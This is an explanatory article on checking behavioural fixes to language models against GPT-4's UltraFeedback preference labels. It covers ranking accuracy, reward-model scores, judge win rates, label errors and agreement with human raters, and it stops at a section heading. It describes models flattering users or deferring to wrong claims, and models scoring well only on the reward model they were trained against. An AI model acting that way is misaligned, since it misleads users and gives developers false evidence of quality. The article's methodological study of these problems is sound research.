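# AI-generated preference labels as ground truth for checking behavioural fixes

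## How preference labels are used to check a behavioural fix

A behavioural fix is a change to a language model that is meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest as they were. Typical targets are flattery, needless refusal and made-up facts. The developer may train the model further, rewrite its standing instructions or alter its internal activations while it runs. The developer then has to show that the behaviour changed and that nothing else got worse. The behaviour that the fix aims to change is the target axis. Any other quality that the fix should not damage, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, is a side-effect axis.

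Side effects are common and hard to predict. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) deleted the components tied to one category of refusal, such as refusals over copyright, from the activations of open models. Other categories often shifted about as much as the intended one. Sometimes deleting the components for category A shifted category B a lot, but deleting those for B barely shifted A. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of such interventions, suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse, and the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. A developer therefore cannot rely on a check that someone else ran.

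Some side effects of a behavioural fix can be measured against an answer key. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tries to reduce how often a model picks a wrong option because the user suggested it, and checks for side effects by measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Helpfulness has no answer key, so checking it requires preference labels, each recording which of two answers a judge thinks is better.

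A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". People can do the marking, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers use a model instead. The best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. A check that counts errors against such labels treats them as ground truth, whether or not they are accurate.

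### A model trained to flatter less

Suppose a developer has a chatbot, π₀, that flatters users. When a user pastes in a mediocre short story and asks for an honest opinion, the chatbot calls it a triumph. (π is the usual symbol for a model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer.) The developer trains π₀ on pairs that mark the frank answer as chosen and the gushing one as rejected, which produces a new model, π₁. The developer claims that π₁ flatters less than π₀ and is just as helpful and truthful. To test for side effects on helpfulness and truthfulness, the developer sets aside 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts not used in training, along with their answers and GPT-4's labels. To test for flattery, the developer writes a separate set of prompts likely to elicit it.

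The developer also has to define flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image while sacrificing independent judgement or due correction. Warmth does not count, nor does agreeing with a user who is right. The definition still covers separate behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering the activations of Qwen3-30B along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed how much the model deferred to users, but barely affected genuine agreement and did not affect praise. A fix for agreeing with wrong claims may therefore do nothing about excessive praise for bad short stories. The fix in the example targets the praise, but the same training could easily change how the model behaves in an argument too.

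In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1 to keep a correct answer when the user pushes back. On one dataset, the model gave way without good reason 32.9 percentage points less often. It also became 48.9 to 53.7 points less likely to correct itself when it was wrong and was shown real evidence. A check that measured only how often the model gave way without good reason would have counted the fix as a success and missed the second change, which matters for truthfulness. The problem may be general. Comparisons across frontier and open-weight models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggest the same trade-off between deferring less to users and taking up good information.

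### From labels to rewards

Checks borrow their formulas from training, so a little of that machinery is needed first. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), and it turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. A reward model is a network that computes r, trained so that the formula gives high probability to the preferences in the dataset. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to train a language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)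 when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model supplies them.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for one. The implicit reward of an answer is

r̂(x, y) = β log( π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

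which is how much more probable the training has made that answer, on a log scale, times a constant β that sets how tightly the training ties the model to its starting point. DPO puts r̂ into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains on the pairs directly.

### Who writes, who labels and who judges

A check involves four roles. Some model wrote the answers in the dataset, and the labeller gave them the scores or preferences stored there. The judge scores new answers when the developer tests the fix. The fourth role is the fixed model itself, π₁ in the example.

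In practice, the same model often fills more than one of these roles. Cui and colleagues collected answers from 17 models, including GPT-4, and had GPT-4 label them all. They trained a reward model, UltraRM, on those labels and some older preference data, then used it to improve a chat model called UltraLM-13B. GPT-4 also judged the outcome, so it was assessing a model that had learned indirectly from its own labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists GPT-4 first of the 17, with an average score of 4.498 out of 5, just ahead of the related GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4.483. GPT-4 may well have been the best writer in that pool, so the ranking does not prove favouritism, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

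### Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs

The cheapest check needs no new text at all. The developer feeds π₁ both stored answers from each held-out pair and reads off how probable the model makes each one. Over N pairs,

ranking accuracy = (1/N) × number of pairs with log π₁(y⁺|x) ≥ log π₁(y⁻|x)

A variant counts the pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, r̂(x, y⁺) > r̂(x, y⁻). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists this variant as "rewards/accuracies" among the figures that the software logs. The page's quick-start example trains on UltraFeedback.

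The two versions can disagree about the same pair. If π₀ gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and the fix changes these to −118 and −103, the pair is correct by implicit reward because the chosen answer became more probable and the rejected one less probable. But the pair is wrong by ranking accuracy, because π₁ still makes the rejected answer about three million times (e¹⁵) more probable than the chosen one. Implicit reward measures how training changed the two probabilities, rather than which is higher afterwards. It has no "before" value, because π₀ compared with itself gives every answer an implicit reward of zero.

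*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how far the DPO loss on a wrongly ordered pair must fall before the model ranks the pair correctly. With β at 0.1, the loss on the pair above starts at 0.693, as it does for every pair, and the fix lowers it to 0.474, but the order becomes correct only when the loss reaches 0.127. In the paper's experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss. An unchanged ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a fix did no harm, because ranking accuracy barely moves even when training is changing the model.

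Length is also a problem. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so longer answers get lower totals. This counts against chosen answers, which tend to be longer. Dividing by length corrects for this, but the result then describes an adjusted distribution, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody quite knows how to sample from it.

The bigger limitation is that ranking accuracy measures how π₁ ranks old answers by other models, not what it now writes. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's own fresh answers to a baseline. Both rose early in training, but once the weights had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. A small fix for flattery may keep the weights in the range where the two measures agree, but a larger one may move them out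 of it, and ranking accuracy alone would not show that this had happened.

Researchers still use held-out pairs to compare models because the same pairs can be reused for every model with almost no extra work. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, held out 10% of UltraFeedback, kept at most 256 pairs from each of nine prompt sources, and drew from these the 512 pairs on which they compared their trained models. For each pair, they measured the gap log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), whose sign determines whether the model ranks the pair correctly. They were studying which data sources contribute most to a model, not whether a fix did damage. However, they also repeated the same training with different random seeds to see how much the gaps vary by chance, and any check of a fix could do the same. If the gaps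 of π₁ differ from those of π₀ by no more than this variation, the developer has no grounds for attributing the difference to the fix.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to the flattery case. It aims to train OLMo-3-7B with DPO without the accompanying rise in sycophancy, and it uses loss on the training pairs and benchmark accuracy to measure what the model should keep. The loss shows how far the model moved towards the preference data but not whether its answers got better, which is presumably why the paper also uses benchmark accuracy.

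### Scores from a reward model

The remaining checks make the model write. The developer gives π₀ and π₁ the same prompts, collects an answer y₀ and an answer y₁ to each, and lets a reward model trained on the labels score both:

average change = (1/N) × Σ [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

The prompts need to be the same because a single reward score has no fixed meaning. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding to the reward r any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference unchanged. It also leaves unchanged the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so that difference does have a fixed meaning.

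*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to check whether a fix meant to make a model's answers more varied had lowered their quality. On UltraFeedback prompts, the reward score was 0.01 lower than with ordinary RLHF for Gemma-7B and 0.03 lower for Llama-3.2-1B. These losses are tiny, since a gap of 0.03 in the Bradley–Terry formula means a predicted preference of 50.7% to 49.3%. However, the same reward model had been used to train the models. A model trained to score well with one reward model will tend to score well with it afterwards, so the scores cannot separate real quality from a learned ability to get high scores from that reward model.

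A reward model also only approximates the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) applies the usual test, measuring how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher reward on 1,024 pairs from UltraFeedback's test set. Those pairs may contain little frank criticism of a user's short story, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how the reward model handles the answers that π₁ produces.

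Cui and colleagues offer some evidence that UltraRM tracks quality in new text. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt from UltraLM-13B and kept the one UltraRM scored highest, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 76.5% to 91.5%. But the judge was GPT-4, so the result mostly confirms that UltraRM had learned GPT-4's standard. Using several reward models helps a little. Tamine and colleagues scored answers with three, including UltraRM, and the results were broadly similar, except that two prompt sources differed from the rest on UltraRM's scores.

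### A judge that compares before and after

Instead of training a reward model, the developer can show both answers to a judge, along with the rubric (the written scoring instructions) that the labeller had, and ask which is better. The result is a win rate:

win rate of π₁ = (wins + ½ × ties) / N

A value of 50% means the judge saw no overall difference. Another method is to compare each of the two models with the same third model. Cui and colleagues compared UltraLM-13B, before and after RLAIF, with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They randomly switched the order of the answers because the order can influence judges. On the Evol-Instruct prompts, UltraLM-13B won 39.9% of comparisons before RLAIF and 57.8% after. Counting ties as half a win, its score rose from about 47% to about 63%.

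A comparison of this kind judges what the model writes now, by roughly the standard that produced the labels, which is clearly better than ranking old answers. But it doesn't show the reason for each verdict. If π₁ wins 500 of the 1,000 prompts and loses 500, the fix may have changed nothing, or it may have made the answers more truthful and less helpful in equal measure. In the flattery case, if the judge prefers flattering answers, a fix that works will look like a drop in quality, and the developer may weaken it unnecessarily.

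The judge can also be given a narrower question. For example, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two sets of answers was more varied, on 50 prompts. With so few comparisons, a model can win 40% or 60% of them by chance even when both models' answers are equally varied.

### Scores axis by axis

The most informative check scores every answer on each quality separately and compares the averages. For each axis k,

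change on axis k = (1/N) × Σ [ sₖ(x, y₁) − sₖ(x, y₀) ]

UltraFeedback can help show which qualities a fix has changed because GPT-4 gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Suppose π₀, the model before the fix, gets 4 on all four, and π₁, the model after it, gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for truthfulness and 4 for the other two. Both average 4, so a binarised label, which turns several scores into a single chosen-or-rejected verdict, would have no basis for preferring either. The separate scores show that the model has become less truthful. Real rankings also depend on which quality is judged. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) ranked GPT-4 first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first and PaLM 2 fell from sixth overall to fourteenth.

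None of UltraFeedback's four axes measures flattery, so the developer has to add one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses a simple judge prompt that rates from 0 to 10 how much an answer agrees with or flatters the user, and a separate prompt for helpfulness. Because the first prompt counts agreement, an answer gets a higher sycophancy score for agreeing with the user even when the user is right. *FIGS* (2026) uses a more careful method, in which the judge reads a whole conversation and scores sycophancy and appropriate empathy under separate prompts. The main figure for each axis is the share of scenarios, out of 390 for sycophancy and 110 for empathy, with a score of 2 or worse. A chatbot that became franker but colder would do well on the sycophancy scenarios and badly on the empathy ones.

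A human baseline also helps developers decide what score to aim for. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the judge scores human replies to the same requests for advice. People validate each other's emotions too, so a developer who pushes π₁'s rate of validation far below the human rate may have overshot.

An axis-by-axis check can catch harm only on the axes someone thought to include, and guesses about the others are unreliable. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) measured sycophancy and refusal at the same points in training, using 400 prompts for sycophancy and 296 harmful requests for refusal. Sycophancy moved a good deal in both directions, but refusal did not consistently change with it, although one might expect a model that is less eager to please to refuse harmful requests more firmly.

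The Llama-3.1 model that stopped accepting evidence is an even harder case, because the damage appears only when the user responds with an argument. UltraFeedback stores single replies to single prompts, and Cui and colleagues left multi-turn conversation for later work. A developer could score π₁ on all 1,000 held-out prompts, on all four axes and with no labelling errors, and still miss the damage.

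## How UltraFeedback was labelled and what its labels encode

Using models to label preferences goes back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. As Cui and colleagues summarise it, a language model revises its own answers to fit a set of written rules. A model also compares pairs of answers against those rules, and its choices replace human labels about harm. In 2023 researchers at Google compared RLAIF with RLHF directly. Cui and colleagues credit that study and one other early study with showing that AI feedback could beat human feedback on some specific tasks. But the early AI-labelled datasets covered narrow domains, and UltraFeedback was an attempt to build one for general chat.

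The main attraction of AI labels is their low cost. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of $0.67 per human preference label. They put the cost of automatic scoring against a reference answer from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, at about half a cent.

The simplest way to get a preference from a model is to ask which of two answers is better, but the order of the answers can affect its choice more than their quality does. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a small open model that compares answers this way, on pairs that people had already judged. It picked the answer people preferred 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. The average over both orders is 55.4%, barely better than guessing. In UltraFeedback, a model instead scores each answer, and the answer with the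 higher score is taken as the preferred one. This method works only if a score of 4 means roughly the same thing each time.

### Prompts and answers

The 63,967 prompts come from six existing collections. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the number from each, and these add up to one fewer than the published total.

| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | Standard language tasks, many with reference answers |
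| ShareGPT | 19,948 | Conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | Conversations that models generated |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | Questions with a false premise |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | Questions that invite a common misconception |

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four of their 17 models at random. Three were commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), and the other 14 were open models ranging from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to LLaMA2-70B-Chat. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family so that the family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. If every answer in that style were good, a reward model could learn to reward the style.

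To vary the answers further, the researchers added a randomly chosen principle to each model's system prompt. They wrote one principle for each quality they cared about and had GPT-4 write ten more. Under the handwritten helpfulness principle, the model should provide content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". A model following this principle will probably praise a mediocre short story more than usual, so some of the stored answers may be more flattering than the models' normal ones. This matters to a developer who uses these answers to check a fix for flattery. Under another principle, the model should end with its confidence as a percentage, and such percentages appear in the dataset.

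### GPT-4's two verdicts on each answer

GPT-4 gave each answer four ratings, each with its own rubric. For instruction-following, 1 means the answer is irrelevant, 3 means it partly complies, and 5 means it meets every requirement. GPT-4 also had to explain each score in writing.

GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent, but a score may therefore depend on the other answers in the set. For example, a decent answer may get a 5 alongside three bad ones but a 4 alongside three good ones. A developer who has a judge score π₁'s answers one at a time therefore can't safely compare the results with the stored scores. It is safer to have the judge score the answers of π₀ and π₁ together.

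A separate request gave GPT-4 a single answer and instructions to act as a teacher. GPT-4 wrote advice for improving the answer, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The average of the four ratings and this overall score are therefore two possible measures of overall quality in UltraFeedback.

Averaging the ratings seems to work slightly better than using the overall score. Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each and tested them on four sets of human preferences. The results were nearly equal on three sets, but on the fourth, which the training data did not include, the average scored 65.2% and the overall score 62.0%. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, on pairs built each way. Its average benchmark score was 61.0 with the averaged ratings and 60.3 with the overall score.

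The overall score also had a bug. The developers of Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot trained on UltraFeedback, used that score to pick their pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Notus*. When Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the chosen answers by score, it found hundreds with a perfect 10 and a highly negative written critique, and it reported the bug. That is a small share of 64,000 prompts, but because the highest-scoring answer is chosen, a false 10 almost always puts a bad answer in the chosen position.

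Argilla then rebuilt the pairs from the four ratings. Ivison and colleagues used its version, which they describe as manually cleaned. An early copy of the overall scores may still contain the errors, so a developer should record which version of UltraFeedback a check uses and which scores produced the pairs.

### From sixteen scores to one pair

One prompt in the dataset asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Cui and colleagues print the four answers with their instruction-following scores. The first column below gives those scores, and the other three columns are invented to illustrate the calculation.

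| Answer by | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| UltraLM-13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The real scores already give some idea of what the labeller rewards. The user asked for a consensus, and GPT-4's own answer gives one in two short paragraphs: with a meal containing healthy fats, perhaps in the morning. As labeller, GPT-4 marked this answer down for leaving out detail on the factors involved and gave full marks to the two longer answers, one of them a four-point numbered list. A single prompt can't establish a bias towards length, but here GPT-4 clearly counted thoroughness as part of "following the instruction".

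*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for the next step, binarisation. The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes "rejected". In the example, two answers tie for first place, so something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, decides which one is chosen. Unless the developer removes ties, the other top answer then has a one-in-three chance of being marked as rejected. If GPT-4's answer is chosen over LLaMA2's, the pair favours truthfulness over helpfulness. Reversing their order in the file would reverse that preference without any change in the scores.

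The size of the gap disappears too. A pair with averages of 4.5 and 3.5 looks exactly like a pair with averages of 4.5 and 4.25. Cui and colleagues kept this information when they trained their own reward model, UltraRM. They used all the available pairs for each prompt and added the gap to the training loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

Here m is the difference between the two label scores, rescaled so that it never exceeds 1. When m is large, the reward model has to give the answers scores that are further apart to get the same loss. A dataset that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" has no m, so a check built on it counts a trivial mistake and a serious one equally.

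Ties between answers are probably common. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, so the full dataset could have 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues list 340,025. Equal average ratings may well account for most of the missing 11%, because the average of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) binarises differently, splitting the answers at the median overall score. Under that rule, all four answers to an easy prompt can count as good and all four answers to a hard one as bad. Two papers that report accuracy on UltraFeedback may therefore use different labels.

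Sometimes the scores are wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a prompt that asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and wants only a short answer. One model correctly replied "LaVern Baker" and got an average score of 2.75. Another replied "Cher", added an unrelated question about a Dylan Thomas poem, and got 3.25. A third named a "Mr. Featherstone", went on to several off-topic questions, and got 3.0. The last replied "Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%)" and got 2.5. The usual recipe would mark "Cher" as chosen. If the correct answer were the rejected one, a check based on ranking accuracy would count it as an error for π₁ to prefer the correct answer. This example isn't typical, because it comes from the 1% of prompts on which the labels fit an automatic reference score worst.

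### Whether the labels trade safety for helpfulness

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, argues more generally that the binarised labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and that other reasonable trade-offs would have produced different labels. It re-scored 500 random pairs with three scorers and counted how often each preferred the chosen answer. Two were general reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which was trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM-8B agreed on 74.6%. The third was ArmoRM's safety component, trained on a separate safety dataset called BeaverTails. It agreed on only 45.2% of pairs, which is below chance.

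The ArmoRM figure is weaker evidence than Skywork's 73.0%, because ArmoRM has learned from some of the labels it is being used to confirm. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ArmoRM predicts 19 separate scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. One of these scores is UltraFeedback's honesty rating, which *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses as a separate measure. Skywork's figure is based on 500 pairs and has a margin of error of about four points.

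The 45.2% has a similar margin of error, so the true figure is probably between about 41% and 50%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.033, meaning that coin flips would give a result at least this far from 50% about once in thirty tries. The result shows fairly clearly that the safety score and the labels have little to do with each other, but it is only thin evidence that the relationship is negative.

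Agreement between the safety scores and the labels could fall below 50% without any conflict between values. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback, so most of its prompts resemble the ones about vitamin D and film songs. Neither answer to such a prompt is dangerous, so any difference between their safety scores may come from wording or length. If the differences were pure noise, agreement would be about 50%. If the safety scorer also mildly preferred shorter answers, agreement would fall below 50%, because chosen answers tend to be longer.

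Suppose that a share c of the pairs involves a real conflict, that the label always favours the less safe response in those pairs, and that the safety score matches the label half the time on the rest. Agreement is then (1 − c)/2, so 45.2% implies that c is about 10%, or between 1% and 18% given the margin of error. Even on these assumptions, which favour the paper's reading, the trade-off would affect a minority of the labels. Comparing prompts for which a helpful answer could do harm with harmless prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. If the labels do sacrifice safety, agreement should be much lower on the potentially harmful prompts.

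If the labels favoured unsafe answers, a model trained on them should become less safe. Ivison and colleagues measured safety with two benchmarks, one for how often a model produces toxic text and one for how well it tells malicious requests from harmless ones that look similar. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 before DPO on UltraFeedback and 91.9 after. Training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, lowered the score to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and 58.1 with the 2024 votes, which shows that the choice of training data can change the score.

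In the same paper, the safety score fell to 87.5 when Ivison and colleagues trained only on the pairs with ShareGPT prompts, which fits the trade-off reading better. These prompts come from real users, so they may include more requests where helpfulness and safety conflict. But the drop could also mean that the model refused more harmless requests, since the second benchmark penalises those refusals as well as unsafe answers.

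The out-of-domain explanation seems more likely for most of the 45.2%. The labels do fix a trade-off, but only among the four qualities that GPT-4 rated. Averaging gives truthfulness and helpfulness equal weight, so a developer who would weight them differently should not use the average. For the 1-to-10 score, GPT-4 weighed the qualities itself, and the weights were not recorded. Safety is not one of the four qualities, so good results on UltraFeedback don't show that a fix left safety unchanged. A developer who needs to check safety can use a dataset that labels harm separately, such as PKU-SafeRLHF. *CleanRM* (2026) and other recent papers use this dataset, which has more than 30,000 dialogues rated for both helpfulness and harm.

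### Gaps in the prompts and the age of the labels

The TruthfulQA questions cause a different problem because TruthfulQA is also a popular benchmark, and a developer might use it as a separate check on whether a fix damaged truthfulness. If the fix was trained on UltraFeedback, the model may already have seen the questions. Cui and colleagues removed 48 prompts that overlapped with three test sets, but they did not check other benchmarks thoroughly, and they advise users to do so. Such overlaps can be large. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* notes that the developers of an earlier Skywork reward model removed 4,957 pairs from their training data because they matched prompts in a benchmark.

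Including the TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback may have little practical effect. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on those 811 prompts alone, its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on UltraFeedback without them raised the score to 69.3, so that gain did not come from seeing the questions. Still, 811 pairs make for a very short training run, and there is little downside to removing them.

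For the flattery example, the mix of tasks matters more. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort the prompts of several preference datasets by type. In UltraFeedback, 49% were requests for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6% of each dataset. A request for an opinion on a pasted short story probably falls under editing or a similar category. Among 1,000 held-out prompts, the developer can expect perhaps 20 to 60 in that category, and many of those will ask for corrections rather than an opinion. A change in how π₁ responds to people's own work would therefore barely affect the total.

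The answers and the labeller both date from 2023. GPT-4's average ratings of the models in the pool ranged from 2.57 for Falcon-40B-Instruct to 4.50 for GPT-4 itself. Four models drawn at random from this pool often include a strong one and a very weak one, which makes the better answer obvious. Checking a behavioural fix means comparing two versions of the same model, which is much harder. A judge that does well on UltraFeedback's pairs may therefore do much worse at telling π₀ from π₁.

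A current model would also get close to full marks on the same rubric. A side-effect check can still work, since it looks for drops, but it will miss a drop from an excellent answer to a good one if both get a 5. Where the answer to a question has since changed, the stored label may reward the old answer, making a model with newer knowledge seem less truthful for answering correctly.

The age of the answers appears to matter less for training. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 pairs, from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the pool. Training on these sets gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. They conclude that GPT-4's decisions about which answer is better matter more than how good the answers are. This helps to explain why researchers still train on UltraFeedback, as *CleanRM* did in October 2026. But the result gives little indication of whether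 the same pairs are hard enough to expose a side effect.

### Audits and re-annotations in 2025 and 2026

Djuhera and colleagues checked five open preference datasets by scoring both answers in each pair with a reward model. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs, similar to the 73.0% that Skywork's model reached on the 500-pair sample. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of code, where errors are easier to spot. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some preferences are arbitrary or are between almost identical answers. They built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five by keeping pairs with good prompts and a chosen answer that the reward model also scored higher. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five and gives better results on key benchmarks.

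The reward model makes errors too, so this doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. If GPT-4 and the reward model are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about 75% of pairs. If they tend to make the same errors, they could agree just as often while each being less accurate. An audit by another model can find suspicious pairs, but it can't determine which model is wrong.

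The same difficulty affects an older finding by Shen and colleagues (2024), cited in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback did little better than chance on difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test of reward models, and they blamed noise in the labels. But the model did just as badly when trained on HH-RLHF, which has human labels, so the problem is not unique to AI labelling. When Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback alone, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 61.0 on RewardBench overall and the 70-billion version scored 73.6. Both used the same labels, so at least part of the smaller model's weakness came from its size.

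Lee and colleagues went further and replaced the suspicious labels. They had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each prompt and scored the stored answers by their similarity to it. They then took the 1% of prompts where these scores agreed least with GPT-4's labels, and trained LLaMA-3-8B twice, once with the old labels and once with preferences from the new scores. With the new preferences, six of the eight reported results improved and two got worse, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points and the largest loss was 2.8, on a benchmark where repeated runs of similar training had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points. The relabelling may have helped slightly, but the experiment is too noisy to be sure.

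Their method of finding bad labels also misses some that matter for checking a fix. It compares old and new scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional. The similarity for the *Overboard* question is about 0.67, low enough to stand out. But if four good answers have labels of 4.5, 4.25, 4.5 and 4.25 and reference scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the similarity is 0.996 even though the order is completely reversed. The method therefore overlooks wrong preferences between answers of similar quality, and π₀ and π₁ usually produce such answers.

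*ActiveUltraFeedback* replaces the answers as well as the labels. Melikidze and colleagues collect answers from 30 open models in 12 families, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For each prompt, they use a reward model to pick two answers worth comparing, instead of having a judge rate four. The reward model consists of several small networks on a shared base, and the spread of their predictions, σ, measures its uncertainty. Each answer gets an optimistic score, r + βσ, and a pessimistic one, r − βσ, where r is the predicted reward and β sets the width of the range. One of their two new methods, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the largest gap between the optimistic score of one answer and the pessimistic score of the other. A large language model then judges which answer is better, and they train the reward model on the result before the next batch. The new datasets match or beat older approaches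 with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with large gaps in quality, whereas Lee and colleagues got their best results from prompts on which all the answers were good and close in quality. With one training method, that third of the data gave LLaMA-3-8B a win rate of 25.2% on AlpacaEval, against 17.5% for the whole dataset. A check of a fix needs the close comparisons, whichever kind is better for training. If the developer in the flattery example held out 1,000 pairs from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the answers would be more up to date, but the selection would favour pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. π₁ could easily score well on those pairs even if it had become slightly less helpful.

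## How far AI labels agree with human raters

An audit by another model can't settle which labels are wrong, so the obvious way to test labels for qualities such as helpfulness is to ask people. Developers who skip that step reason that GPT-4's labels can replace human ones in a check with little loss, because a chatbot should give the answers people prefer and GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

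The claim that AI labels agree with human raters comes mainly from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 66% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time. Excluding ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict. Raters called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or its fluency may have persuaded them.

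The figures without ties leave out about a third of the comparisons, mostly close ones. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for similar ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Random guessing would give 50%. The versions of a chatbot before and after a fix for flattery, π₀ and π₁, are about as similar as two chatbots get, so the developer should expect agreement closer to 70% than to 85%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety and merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict, whereas a check of side effects needs to assess those qualities separately.

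### UltraFeedback's own test against people

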